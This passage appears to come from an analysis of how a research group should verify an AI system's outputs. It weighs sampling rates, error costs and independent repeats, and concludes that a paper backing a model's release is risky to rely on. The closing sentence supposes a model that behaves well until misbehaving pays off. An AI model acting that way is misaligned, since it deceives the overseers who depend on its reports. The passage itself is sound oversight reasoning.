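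Under this plan, the group would check 29% of its routine analyses in the long run if the true error rate is 1.1%, and 50% if it is 6%. The share checked in a single year can be quite different. Mayureesawan (2014), in *A Study of the Effect of Length of Production Line*, simulated plans of this size and found that Dodge's formulas were reliable at all the settings tested only when the line had 2,000 items or more. For lines of 200 items, the share checked differed from the formula's result by up to 14 percentage points.

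If output 301 is a finding the group wants to publish, other people will build on it, and a mistake might waste a total of 600 days of their time and the group's. The usual check now saves 4 to 21 days on average, so the group should check every such finding. After the check, between 0.4% and 2.4% of the findings would still be wrong. An independent repeat that takes ten days and catches 70% of the remaining errors would save 2 to 10 days. Even on the pessimistic estimate, the repeat is barely worth the effort, so the group reserves it for findings that open a new project or that many others are likely to use. The group also states in each paper which parts Lean checked, which parts a specialist checked, and which parts nobody checked, because readers bear part of the risk.

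The third possibility is that output 301 is a paper that supports the release of a new model. Nobody can check the paper's central judgement. For such judgements, the group estimated a 25% chance of error, or about 6% if the system had first correctly answered 19 of 20 questions with hidden answers. Suppose a wrong paper would do damage equal to a million days of work, and holding back the release would lose 10,000 days. Under the rule from Kuhle's model, with the days lost by holding back in place of the days spent on a check, the group could rely on the paper only if its chance of being wrong were below 1%, and both estimates are well above that.

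The group can still use the paper. Specialists check the code and the counts, repeat the main experiments and test the theory behind them. They then list every inference they can't verify and ask whether the case for release would still hold if all of them were wrong. If it would, the decision doesn't depend on the system's track record. If it wouldn't, the group should advise against any release, including a small trial. The first users in a trial might quickly run into common faults, but they would be unlikely to expose a model that behaves well until it has something to gain by misbehaving.
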